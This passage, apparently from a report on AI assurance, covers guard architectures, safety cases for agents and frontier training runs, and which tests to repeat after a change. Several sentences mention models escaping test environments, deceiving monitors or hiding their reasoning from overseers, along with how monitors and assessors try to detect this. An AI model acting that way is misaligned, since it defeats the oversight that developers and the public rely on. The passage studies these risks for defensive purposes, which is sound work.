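Engineers can estimate the overlap by planting faults. Suppose they plant 200, simulation misses 20, and the hardware tests also miss 10 of those 20. If the hardware tests miss about 10% of all the planted faults, independent tests would share only about two misses. With only 20 cases, the true proportion of simulation's misses that the hardware tests also miss could be between about 27% and 73%, so both tests could miss between 3% and 7% of all faults. Somebody also had to think of each planted fault, so this experiment can't measure how often both tests miss a fault that nobody has imagined.

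### Guarding AI with simpler parts

Bloomfield and Rushby give the most detailed argument for putting simple guards around an AI system. They define assurance as a justified claim that the failure rate will not exceed some limit, such as one in a million demands. Testing alone can't support a very low limit. For traditional critical systems, engineers also rely on an almost complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design prevents them. Nobody has that understanding of a neural network, because developers develop its behaviour by experiment from a limited set of examples.

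They conclude that the safety case should rely on the AI as little as possible. Simpler systems should guard it, including some that engineers have designed and verified conventionally. The case can then provide strong assurance for the complete system while assuming very little about the AI. Engineers did something similar when they had to use commercial software of uncertain origin in critical systems.

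They contrast this with what they call the trustworthiness perspective, in which the aim is to assure the AI itself through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. A real safety case can combine the two, and they describe the balance in terms of "credit", the amount of assurance claimed from the AI's own good behaviour.

The main objection is that a guard often has to perceive the same surroundings as the AI. A self-driving car's guard has to know where the other vehicles are, and finding them in camera images takes another neural network, which is as difficult to assure as the AI's own. If developers trained both networks on similar images, both may miss the same pedestrian, and the guard then can't correct the AI's error.

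Bloomfield and Rushby raise this objection themselves and accept that such systems need both perspectives. To address it, they propose building guards in levels. A guard that uses machine learning for perception would have its own guard, which would be simpler or work differently, and the last guard would be conventional. They also suggest using diverse sensors and methods, and dividing the operating conditions into very small domains.

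This works if the last guard can prevent the harm using something it can measure. In a car, the last guard could be a radar and the stopping-distance rule, although the radar may still miss something. For an AI agent, it could be a limit on payments or a list of permitted tools. It's hard to think of an equivalent for a chatbot that must not help with a poisoning, because the harm lies in the meaning of the text. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards depend on well-defined safety requirements. For general-purpose AI, they give a larger role to resilience (limiting the damage and recovering after a failure), though they note that it doesn't directly apply where the harm would be irreversible.

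### Safety cases for AI agents and training runs

Few researchers have assembled a complete case for an AI agent. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and other autonomous systems, published between January 2019 and March 2026. They conclude that most papers on monitoring specify a local safeguard but don't connect requirements, simulation, evidence from operation and records that an auditor could check. For example, researchers might report a good detection rate for a monitor without stating which hazard the monitor addresses or how low its miss rate needs to be.

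This conclusion is the review's interpretation of the field, and the review does not count the monitoring papers that lack the full chain. Its other counts are consistent with the conclusion. Of the 105 papers mainly about agents' behaviour, 97 built and reported a benchmark, and none contributed an assurance case. Only 14 of the 262 papers were mainly about whether a system stays valid over time. One person selected all the papers, and the review did not assess their quality, so these figures describe what researchers publish, not how good it is.

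In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this a long-term aim and acknowledges that it will be difficult to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

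According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's proposed safeguards include a live monitor with a high detection rate that would alert a person and automatically pause the training run before it led to harm. OpenAI also recommends keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do and having models from partway through training attack its own test environments. The guidelines don't cover the use of a model after training, inside or outside the company.

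The AI commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called the full version a good list to aim for, but doubted that doing everything on it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. That doubt seems reasonable, because a list of safeguards becomes a safety case only when someone states what each safeguard has to achieve, provides evidence that it does, and identifies what that evidence assumes. Lists of risks also omit the ones nobody has thought of, as the brake guard's engineers omitted slopes.

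OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to the public. The company relies on several layers of protection because, it says, the Hugging Face incident in July showed that isolating a model in a test environment is not enough. Those layers may share a weakness, since a model skilled enough to escape its environment may also be better at deceiving the monitor.

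Outside assessors are now examining part of the evidence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to work against their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The evidence for the third claim depends on the fourth, because finding no attempts in the internal records would mean much less if a model could hide its reasoning. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but considered the arrangement weaker than the employee-level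 access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

### What to repeat after a change

An assurance case helps engineers work out which tests to repeat by letting them find all the evidence that depends on the part they changed. New brake pads, for example, affect the assumed deceleration but not the sweep of the code.

| Change | Repeat | Usually still valid |
|---|---|---|
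| Threshold | Check of the stopping distance, input sweep with a new oracle, simulation, error counts on fresh data | Measurements of the brakes and of the message delays |
| Monitor code | Full sweep or proof, timing under load, fault injection | The argument for the rule, and the measurements of the car |
| Hardware | Sweep on the new processor, all delay measurements, fault injection, track tests if sensors or brakes changed | The proof of the rule, if the new measurements meet its assumptions |
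| AI model | Monitor coverage and false alarms, timing under load, protection of the guard's memory, adversarial tests | The sweep and proof of the guard's own code |
| Operating conditions | Checks of every assumption about roads, traffic or users, new simulation scenarios, statistical estimates | The sweep, if the code and processor are the same |

The row for the AI model is easy to overlook because the guard has not changed. Terrosi and colleagues found in simulation that a retrained driving network can create hazards that the guard handles badly. Monitors that read a model's reasoning have the same problem, as with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

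Some changes are easy to miss. A new compiler version can produce different machine code from the same source, so it counts as a change to the monitor code. A company that uses another firm's language model over the internet may not notice when the provider updates it. Mirto and colleagues point out that an agent's behaviour can drift as its memory fills up or the workflow around it changes. Recording the version of every component helps track changes to the compiler and the model, but detecting drift requires running a fixed set of tests at regular intervals.

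Developers can also plan for changes. Mirto and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration has issued final guidance on such plans for medical devices that use AI. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one.

Engineers usually repeat the quickest tests first. If they found a coding error only after weeks of bench tests, they would have to correct the code and repeat most of those tests.
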